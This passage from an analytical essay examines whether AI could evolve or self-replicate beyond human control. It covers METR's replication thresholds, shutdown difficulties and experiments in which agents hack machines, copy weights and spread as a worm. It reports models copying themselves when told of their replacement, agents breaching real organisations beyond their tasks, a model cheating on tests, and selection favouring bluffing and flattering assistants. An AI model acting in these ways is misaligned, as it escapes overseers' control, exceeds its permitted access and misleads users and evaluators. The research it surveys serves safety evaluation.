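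That precedent is less reassuring than he suggests. A dog with a hidden fault may bite a few people, but every copy of an AI model shares its faults. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene was reactivated, the kind of hidden failure that worries Müller and colleagues. Still, a farmer can stop planting a poisonous potato. A rare failure in an AI system would end human control over its reproduction only if the failure helped the system copy itself beyond its owners' reach.

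The exchange over deception is partly about what the word means. Boudry argues that language models trained on human writing continue whatever story they are given, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will act like one. Boudry distinguishes this from evolved deception, which would require deceptive systems to leave more successors than honest ones over many generations, whereas developers retrain models that deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and cite a magazine report about an agent that blackmailed a developer.

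Boudry answers that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. But the reply was about the effects of deception, not the model's motives. A false message that leads someone to give an agent a password does the same harm whatever produced it. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

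His point about retraining also has a gap, because developers can only train away deception that they detect. If one version misleads its evaluators and passes a test that an honest version fails, the developer may release the deceptive version and build on it. In that case, successful deception does affect which version gets copied, even if that version has no wish to survive.

Boudry and Friederich had considered a related objection, that an AI might work out how people were selecting it and pretend to be docile. They answer that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the pretence cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair answer about evolution. But they set aside catastrophes from deceptive AI that involve no gradual build-up of selfishness, because they do not consider these Darwinian, and people could lose control in those cases too.

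Self-replication is the most direct challenge to Boudry's argument, since his test is control over reproduction. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. Boudry does not discuss these experiments in *What Does AI Want?*, where he repeats that AI systems have been under "total domestication" for their entire existence. The experiments weaken one possible reason for confidence, that AI systems could not reproduce without people even if they had the chance. They do not prove him wrong, because researchers set them up and no feral population resulted.

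The two sides also disagree about COVID-19. Boudry doubts Müller and colleagues' claim that every way a new animal disease might reach people was known in advance, and points out that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He says a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have reduced the risk without eliminating it. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it should also make him less confident that feral AI is far off.

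### Selection for engagement and apparent helpfulness

Commercial AI lies between deliberate breeding and blind selection. Platforms may select for engagement, as Müller and colleagues point out, and markets may reward an early release more than a safe one. Boudry counts this as breeding too. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit, not blind evolution.

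If the test is who controls reproduction, Boudry is right, because companies decide which versions to release and customers decide which to use. But controlling reproduction does not guarantee that people get the traits they intended. Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from "unconscious" selection, in which people favour some animals or plants without planning to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich mention both, but their argument from foresight is much stronger for methodical selection. Even a useful trait may be unplanned. According to Lord and colleagues, archaeological measurements suggest that large grains evolved because seedlings competed with one another in the environment people had created, rather than through selection for yield.

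Human selection could spread an unwanted trait in AI. Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant on 1,000 questions. Both know the answers to 800. On the other 200, one version admits that it doesn't know, and the other gives a confident wrong answer. Users approve of any answer that seems right, and they notice only a quarter of the wrong ones. The honest version gets 800 approvals. The bluffing version gets 950, because 150 of its wrong answers go unnoticed, so the company keeps it.

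People made every decision in the example, and none of them wanted an assistant that bluffs. The company would have kept the honest version only if each of the 50 bluffs that users noticed had reduced the bluffing version's approvals by more than three. Flattery could spread in the same way, since a company can measure whether users are pleased more easily than whether they are better off. Boudry describes current AI as sycophantic, though he sees this as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated it.

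Boudry and Friederich respond to worries about market competition by pointing out that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite it. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. These cases show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous.

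They are less helpful for traits that users do not notice. A plane crash is obvious and expensive, so it corresponds to a bluff that loses far more than three approvals. Bad advice from a friendly assistant may never be discovered. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would also be harder to regulate. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, but AI has many more uses and its inner workings are largely opaque. They expect this variety of uses to bring many kinds of testing, and see no reason why any of it would favour selfishness. They may be right about selfishness, but bluffing and flattery can spread without it.

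People may also start to protect the systems they have selected. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, argues that developers already pursue self-preservation on behalf of their AI systems by improving them and guarding them against attack and termination. The developers do this for their own purposes, and the AI need not want anything. Müller and colleagues suggest something similar by asking who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC. Boudry dismisses such talk as redundant. He writes that one could equally say poodles' genes manipulate people into finding the dogs cute, but human preferences already explain why poodles exist.

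Boudry's explanation is simpler, and it implies that people can still stop the process. A company can withdraw an assistant that misleads its users, though this becomes harder as the company's income and its customers' work depend more on the product. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would remain, but unless the system can copy itself, someone still has to choose to run each one.

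## The argument that self-replicating AI is dangerous even if it never evolves

If an AI system could copy itself, nobody would have to choose to run each copy. AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, studied this possibility separately from the evolutionary argument. They worried that one capable agent could obtain computers, copy itself onto them and get around obstacles. The resulting population could be dangerous even if every copy were identical.

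### The definition of ARA

The term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals. Pan and colleagues date the proposal to July 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, define a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things on its own:

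- earn money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another

This definition does not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights. Kinniment and colleagues left out that requirement because a person might leak or steal the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful in that case.

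They chose ARA as a threshold because the risks from a system that reaches it are much harder to bound. Evaluators normally test what an agent can do in a limited time and on a limited budget. If the agent can multiply without permission, evaluators have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years.

Some of the harm would take little skill. Kinniment and colleagues mention blackmail, ransomware and paying people to commit crimes. Suppose a scam works once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that tries it ten times a day would succeed about once in three years, but 100,000 copies would succeed about 100 times a day. The copies might also train more advanced successors or get better at designing biological weapons. Either would be far worse, but would require abilities that the first agent may not have.

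According to Pan and colleagues, Anthropic's version of ARA emphasises hacking and deception, and concerns whether a model could survive if nobody intervened to stop it. METR's later and more demanding threat model, rogue replication, requires a model to be able to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to prevent people from shutting it down.

### How a rogue population would start and grow

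Rogue replication begins with a copy that nobody controls. An agent might take its own weights from the company that trained it, a thief might steal them and set the agent running, or someone might deliberately release an agent built on an open-weight model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 2026 paper on replication experiments, points out that a leading company's model acting on its own initiative would face extra barriers. Unlike someone who starts with an open-weight model, it would have to steal or recreate the weights, and it might then need specialised hardware to run them.

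The copy then needs computing power. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. An agent could rent such a cluster or break into someone else's.

Renting computing power works only if the agent earns more than it spends. If a suitable machine costs $20 an hour, an agent that earns $15 an hour eventually runs out of money, while one that earns $25 can save enough to start a second copy, which then earns money too. An agent that steals computing power avoids the rent, but it has to keep the machine's owner from noticing or removing it.

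Earning money has proved difficult for AI agents. Wiblin (2026), in a video about METR's research, describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access. It made nothing in four runs. Agents might earn more through crime, but the trial gives little reason to think that current ones could finance rapid growth.

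### Why a shutdown might fail

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once a population has spread, there is "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) disputes that a distributed network is inherently uncontrollable. Isolation, monitoring and coordinated shutdown can still work, but they have to cover any activity that could continue after individual parts stop.

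AI that runs only in data centres is relatively straightforward to shut down, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), but shutting down a system that has spread across personal computers may not be technically possible. The paper suggests further research into last resorts, such as turning off parts of the electrical grid.

However, the most capable models generally need specialised chips, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A population on ordinary personal computers would have to use much smaller models. For now, the agents hardest to shut down would therefore also be among the least capable. This protection will weaken as small models improve.

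Even a successful shutdown might leave some copies behind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) suggests that replacing the affected computers and networks would make it nearly certain that a rogue AI was gone, but that people are unlikely to do this unless the damage is almost existential in scale. It also describes a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI to track down the rogue one, though the hunter would probably have to be just as unconstrained.

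Governments would also need to identify who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants advising the US president needed to do this before they could shape an international response. The time spent on identification could delay a shutdown while the AI population was still small.

### METR's estimates and later revisions

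In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues thought AI agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, on 12 tasks they considered easier than ARA. The best agent completed four, including finding a password in a set of files and making a phone call through an online service. None completed the other eight, which included setting up an open-weight model on a rented server. One agent was told to make sure its harness would restart after a failure, but it issued a command that would have shut the harness down if the harness had been running on that machine.

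The tasks were easier than ARA, so these failures were good evidence that the agents could not manage it, but success would not have shown that they could. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that further training or a better harness might produce a much more competent agent, and that their results could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

METR later relied on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An aggressive extrapolation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR expected most reasonable methods to give an upper bound below 20 hours. It considered rogue replication very unlikely at that level, since an agent evading police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex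 operations reliably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a METR estimate that the threshold for rogue replication is tasks lasting weeks.

METR acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months and that a breakthrough could invalidate them. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI without independently verifying them.

Time horizons have since become harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, so it is unclear from them whether the model is above or below the 20-hour mark.

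METR had by then also assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected the potential robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

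This assessment is more worrying than the earlier one, but it concerns an easier task. An agent inside an AI company may be able to use the company's computers. To replicate in the wild, it would also have to get its weights out of the company and find a lasting supply of computing power.

### Adapting by reasoning and adapting by selection

The evaluators' argument and the evolutionary one differ mainly in how a population would overcome obstacles. Suppose a cloud company stops accepting the kind of payment that a population of agents uses. An agent capable of ARA works out what went wrong and moves to another company. In an evolving population, no agent has to work this out. If some replicas have inherited instructions to use another company, they keep copying themselves while the rest lose their machines, until nearly all the replicas use the other company.

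Adapting by reasoning requires more capable models than adapting by selection, which can work on agents that never understand their failures, provided they can still copy themselves. But selection usually needs many generations. In the earlier example, the faster variant needed about 33 doublings to make up half the population. An agent that reasons could change its approach within an hour and send the solution to every other copy.

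The two arguments also lead to different expectations about the replicas' goals. Replicas with the same weights and harness would probably behave similarly and might work together towards the same goal. They would also share weaknesses, so a defence that stopped one might stop them all. If the replicas evolved, variants would compete for machines, and those that displaced their rivals would leave more replicas. The population might waste much of its effort on this competition, but its diversity could make it harder to eliminate.

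These are only tendencies. Identical agents could compete if each were instructed to earn as much as possible for itself, and evolving programs sometimes cooperate, as some did in Tierra. Agents that share a model can also coordinate poorly. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents delegating work to new instances often left out essential information, such as account credentials.

Replication by a reasoning agent could also lead to evolution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a self-sustaining population that outlives the task it was deployed for. For example, an agent might copy itself onto more machines to finish a large data-processing job, with instructions for each replica to stop when the job is done. If a few replicas lost that instruction when summarising their notes and passed on the faulty summary, they and their copies would keep replicating after the others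 stopped. Selection would favour the faulty replicas until only they remained.

Grey and Segerie argue that replication and adaptation together create evolutionary pressure, because copies that earn more or evade detection better will replace the others. This is true only if the differences are heritable, and a very capable agent might prevent such differences by checking each copy against the original and deleting any that had changed. Evolution is therefore most likely among agents that can copy themselves but can't keep their copies identical.

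### Whether ARA needs less than general intelligence

An agent could be capable of ARA without matching people at most intellectual work. It would not need to teach children or do original physics. But some of the abilities it would need are much more general than others.

| Ability | Narrow or general | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a working copy | Narrow | This is a software task, and the agent can check whether it worked. |
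| Obtaining computing power | Mostly narrow | Renting a server is routine, but passing identity checks is harder. |
| Earning money | Either | One repeatable fraud might be enough, but running a business takes broad judgement. |
| Replacing a failed strategy | General | The agent cannot know in advance which obstacles it will meet. |
| Surviving attempts at shutdown | General | The people trying to remove it will also change their methods. |

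Current agents are much better at the narrow abilities. Black, Stickland and colleagues found in *RepliBench* that models could rent cloud servers and write self-propagating programs but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. Wiblin reports a similar pattern in METR's more recent findings. Agents do well when they can make many attempts and get quick feedback, but they often show poor judgement on long, messy tasks. For example, an agent running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

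The claim that ARA needs less than AGI is most convincing when people help, because someone who supplies money, accounts and machines does much of the work that agents find hardest. It is less convincing for an agent that has to survive alone for years against determined opponents. That agent would need the same kind of judgement that current systems would need to become AGI.

A rogue population of limited AI agents could commit fraud and extortion without keeping up with the leading AI companies. It could also make it harder for governments to restrain AI development later, and Barnett classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Some AI safety researchers doubt that a rogue population would matter much even if it survived. It would have to keep fighting off attempts to remove it while improving itself with far fewer computers than the leading companies have,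 and people would meanwhile be giving other AI systems, some of them possibly dangerous, access to sensitive work. This is a good reason to doubt that limited agents could take over, but it doesn't rule out the other harms.

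## Whether AI systems can copy themselves, and whether they would start

The evolutionary argument and the evaluators' argument both depend on AI systems being able to copy themselves without human help. Evaluators distinguish capability (whether a system can do something if it tries) from propensity (whether it would try). Most experiments on self-replication measure capability, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. Several agents can now copy themselves in test environments that make the task easy. There is much less evidence that an agent would start without being told to.

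### Tests up to 2025

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported self-replication in 2024. They used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and gave each a harness that let it operate a computer. In one scenario, they set up the agent to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself first. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The agents planned the work themselves and got past obstacles such as missing files and conflicting programs, sometimes by restarting the system.

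Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 to 76 percent for Llama and from 60 to 98 percent for Qwen. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the experiment, says that the systems did not technically meet METR's threshold for ARA, although they could copy their weights and harness and change strategy after an error. The critique still says it is plausible that they had crossed a line, and suggests asking what kinds of self-replication there are and which systems are capable of each.

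Self-replication is easier when the agent already has access to the destination computer, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in the group's 2025 work, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70 percent of the time. This is good evidence that an agent can install a working copy of itself, but it doesn't show that the agent could gain access to a computer to install it on.

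In 2025, Black and colleagues at UK AISI covered more of the problem by testing the skills one at a time. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 groups, ranging from obtaining resources to staying on new computers for long periods. One of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring was lenient, because the model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts at a task. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

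Scoring each step separately can also make an agent look more capable than it is. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90 percent of the time will complete all eight only 43 percent of the time if it can't retry and failures are independent. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

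In May 2026 a group called Palisade Research joined the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each run used two simulated computers on an isolated network. The agent worked from one of them. The other ran a web application with a single, easy security flaw and no further defences. A prompt told the agent to break into the second computer and set up a full copy of a model and its harness there. The researchers counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, and got these results on the simplest target:

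| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
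| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models ran on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. This does not meet Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication, but it does measure the skill that self-replication would require, which rose steeply in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

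The Qwen models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B did best, though it has less than a quarter as many weights as the largest of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model used a different harness, and the Claude and GPT agents used a third one. The results also do not prove that models of the same size are getting better at the whole task. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded four times and its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B, never did, but if the two were equally good, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of all four successes going to the newer model. The improvement at breaking into the target is clearer. The older model gained full control in 36 percent of its runs, leaving out refusals, and the newer one in 81 percent.

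Breaking into the target was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse. It then passed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26 percent of runs. Other researchers had treated break-ins and copying as separate problems, and this result suggests that an agent can be good at one and fail at the other.

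Palisade also tested whether a replica could produce another replica. The researchers saved each successful copy and used it as the attacker in the next round, against a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs in the second round and 6 percent in the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt per round would succeed in all three rounds about once in 1,000 tries. However, a replica on a real network could keep trying, so it might still copy itself despite a low success rate per attempt.

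In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself over the internet from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start, which it passed on with each copy. The sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes, after which they stopped it. The model had no human help after the start, but the researchers had supplied the machines, put a flaw in each, and arranged for every replica to find its next target under the same name.

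They had also given every target the hardware the model needed. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two. Most computers that an agent could break into have much weaker hardware.

Some agents worked out that the model was available on a public website and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from the original machine, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often. An agent built on an open-weight model may therefore need to move only its harness and instructions, as long as the new machine can download the weights from the website.

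While these abilities improved, two leading companies reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

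### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents attacked one prepared target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested how an agent would spread through a varied network. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, and the model worked out an attack for each machine it encountered.

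The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had built common security weaknesses into the network. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and put replicas on 20.4 of them, about 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

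Many of the replicas may have been incomplete. The worm installed the model on captured machines that had a GPU. Less powerful machines received only the harness, which sent queries to a model on one of the GPU machines. These partial copies are like agents that share a hosted model, except that no company hosts it, so no company can cut them off. Defenders could still disable the partial copies by cleaning every infected GPU machine, which would leave them without a model to query.

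The partial copies probably help explain why copying failed so rarely. About 88 percent of the machines the worm controlled ended up with a replica. In Palisade's experiment, where each copy had to include a full set of weights, the figure for Qwen3.6-27B was about 57 percent.

The worm succeeded in large part because of its harness. Earlier researchers had thought that models of this size were too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues argue that small models can reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, so they designed a harness that supplies the relevant knowledge at each stage. The experiment therefore shows what skilled people can build around a small model, and the same model in an ordinary harness might do much worse. But each copy of the worm includes the harness, so people would have to write it only once.

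Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code. They also chose not to give the worm ways to hide, so their results don't show how it would do against defenders looking for it. They released their paper while it was still under peer review.

A failed attack sets back a worm less than it does a human intruder, because another copy can try again. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, discusses a self-sustaining AI worm that was resilient overall even though only about 37 percent of its full attacks succeeded. The newsletter considers that rate high enough to be concerning, but low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future open-weight models.

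### Small models on household devices

Palisade's agents and Guan and colleagues' worm both depended on GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines whether AI could spread through much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, on a team that tests AI for dangerous abilities. They studied different parts of the problem in separate experiments, and no model did everything a real replicator would have to do.

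One part of self-replication is getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, did this on eight of the nine kinds of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists small Nvidia boards, Apple computers and a Google AI chip among them. An ordinary worm works only on the devices its author prepared for, so this ability could let an AI agent copy itself to many more devices.

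Zhou and Freeman also showed that a fairly capable model can run on very poor hardware. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them, and ran a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma across them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study, each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers set up the model themselves. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If setting up one copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a plausible amount for a long technical task, the boxes would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of AIs on such hardware to grow slowly.

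They came closest to full self-replication in a test on eight simulated Android devices. An agent started on one device and had to spread to the others, getting a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

The test left out two of the hardest parts of self-replication. Zhou and Freeman had left the devices unprotected, so the agent didn't have to break in, which is why they describe the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. Its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Holding GLM-5.2 in memory would take at least 250 of the $55 boxes.

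The models that can carry out the whole sequence so far are therefore too large for cheap devices. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also tried a model with 1 billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one television box has. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was an informal trial of a very small model, but it gives some idea of what a single cheap device can run.

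Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. They calculate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. Some news reports made this sound more definite. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman claim only that small models would by then do as well as GLM-5.2 did in a simplified test. The models would still have to get into protected devices and do all their reasoning on slow hardware.

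The projection remains untested. A fair test would put models with 30 billion weights or fewer, released by the end of 2026, through the same eight-device sequence. Success would confirm the forecast about capability, but a further test would have to run the small model on the devices themselves. The forecast comes from a company that sells access to closed models and warns mainly about open-weight ones. However, Palisade and Guan et al. had already found independently that open-weight models on a single GPU could replicate.

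### Copying a few text files

All these experiments are based on the assumption that the weights are the hard part to copy, but agents that call a hosted model don't have to copy them. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that to copy itself, an agent such as OpenClaw only has to put a few text files on another machine and start a freely available program there.

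Current agents can probably copy themselves already, although someone has to pay for each copy's access to the model or the agent has to steal it. The model's host can block the copies if it can tell them apart from its other customers. According to the essay, such agents are not a likely existential threat, but like computer viruses they could do damage and be hard to get rid of, and evolution could quickly make the problem worse.

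Whether an AI agent can copy itself depends on what it has to copy and where. Agents can easily copy text files to a machine they already control. They can copy their weights to a weakly protected machine with a suitable GPU, though not reliably. Nobody has shown an agent that finds its own targets on the open internet, gets past active defences and keeps a population of copies going without help.

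### Attempts without an instruction to copy

An agent with these abilities will not necessarily use them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises two older studies that provide the most direct evidence on whether agents would. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave agents access to a cluster, a group of computers on which software starts and stops copies of programs as needed. More than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure.

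Both studies show that agents can start copying themselves without a direct instruction, but not that they have a general wish to survive. UK AISI says research of this kind shows that models may try to escape human control "to achieve specified goals". If researchers give a model a goal and then reveal that its replacement will not pursue it, the model can carry out the original instruction by copying itself. The result is still worrying because people routinely give agents goals and replace them. But it depends on a situation the researchers arranged, and agents in ordinary use may seldom both learn that they will be replaced and have access to their own weights.

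Zhang and colleagues' result may have a more ordinary explanation. People use clusters because they make it easy to start more copies of a program when there is more work. An agent that starts too many may simply have misjudged what the job required, without any plan to escape, and the operators can still delete the extra copies. But for the evolutionary argument, the motive matters less than whether the copies stay under control. If such an agent had access to machines outside the cluster, the extra copies might end up where nobody could delete them.

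The refusals in Palisade's experiment also give some evidence of how willing models are to replicate. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests to break into a computer and copy a model, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124. Qwen3.6-35B never refused, and Opus 4.6, the most capable of the models, refused only 4 of 40. Developers can evidently train models to refuse such requests, but they have not done so consistently. Some prompts presented the task as a security exercise and others as research or a safety evaluation, so a model may have complied because the request seemed legitimate.

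Refusals are a limited safeguard. Someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. A refusal also shows only how a model responds to a request, not what it would do during a long task if copying itself seemed useful.

Agents have also broken into real organisations. At the end of July 2026, Common Dreams reported that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing. This came days after news that an OpenAI model had broken into two companies on its own. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

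These incidents happened outside a simulation and nobody had asked for them, so they are strong evidence that agents will go beyond the systems they are supposed to work on when doing so helps with a task. They are much weaker evidence about self-replication. Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access, which counts as self-replication only if the agent leaves behind a working copy of itself. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, but software that a model writes is not a copy of the model. Even if such software spread by itself, it would be an ordinary worm unless it also carried the agent's harness and gave the harness access to a model.

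METR's finding about motive fits the experiments on propensity. In each case the agents were pursuing a task or goal that people had given them, but used means that people did not want. If agents start to replicate without being told to, it will probably be because more copies or a safer location would help them complete a task or reach a goal.

### Release, accident and initiative

A population of self-replicating AI systems could begin if someone releases one on purpose, if people lose control of one by accident, or if one escapes on its own initiative. Boudry and Friederich conceded that they could not rule out the first two.

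The experiments give most support to deliberate release, because in each one people chose a model, gave it a harness and told it to spread, much as an attacker would. The attacker would not need a leading company's cooperation. Guan and colleagues' worm used an open-weight model and the computing power of the machines it captured, so no provider could refuse its requests, and each new infection cost nothing extra. People have released self-copying malware for decades, so there is no reason to doubt that someone would be willing to release a self-copying AI.

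It is less certain that someone could do it successfully. The attacker would have to build a harness as good as the one that Guan and colleagues withheld, and make it work against defended machines that nobody had prepared. The attacker might also prefer to keep control, since a criminal who wants ransom payments has little use for a worm that ignores further instructions. Deliberate release would lead to the ecosystem scenario only if the attacker didn't care about control or failed to keep it.

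The two parts of an accidental start have been reported separately. Anthropic's models reached real organisations because people made mistakes in setting up the tests, according to Anadolu Agency, and Zhang and colleagues' agents made copies that nobody had asked for. No one has reported the two happening together and leaving a population that sustained itself. They could easily happen together in research on self-replication, because the agent already has instructions to spread, and a mistake in isolating the network would release it while it was trying to replicate. Guan and colleagues tried to prevent this by confining their worm to a virtual network with several layers of control and by designing the worm with limits on its spread.

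An accident could also start with a routine job. A company might tell an agent to keep a service running no matter what and give it permission to rent servers. The agent could then copy itself to a second provider as a backup, and the company might forget about the backup when it closed the service. This could happen without deception or a break-in, but the agent would have to pay its bills for long enough to make further copies, and current agents are poor at earning money.

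There is the least evidence for AI systems escaping on their own initiative. A system would have to try without being instructed to, have access to its weights, and succeed, and no study has tested all three together. The models that Meinke and colleagues tested sometimes tried, but in a situation the researchers had designed. The Claude models in Palisade's experiment had most of the skill needed but could not access their own weights.

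An open-weight model has no such barrier, because its weights are already public. If it runs as an agent with internet access, it can download another copy of itself, as some of Palisade's agents downloaded Qwen. But it is likely to be less capable than the best closed models, so the remaining steps would be harder for it. That disadvantage shrinks with each generation of open-weight models.

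## How fast self-replicating AI could spread, and what would stop it

A population of self-replicating AI would last only if it spread faster than people removed it, regardless of how it began. Sceptics argue that ordinary computer security would remove copies faster than they could spread.

### Why ordinary security might be enough

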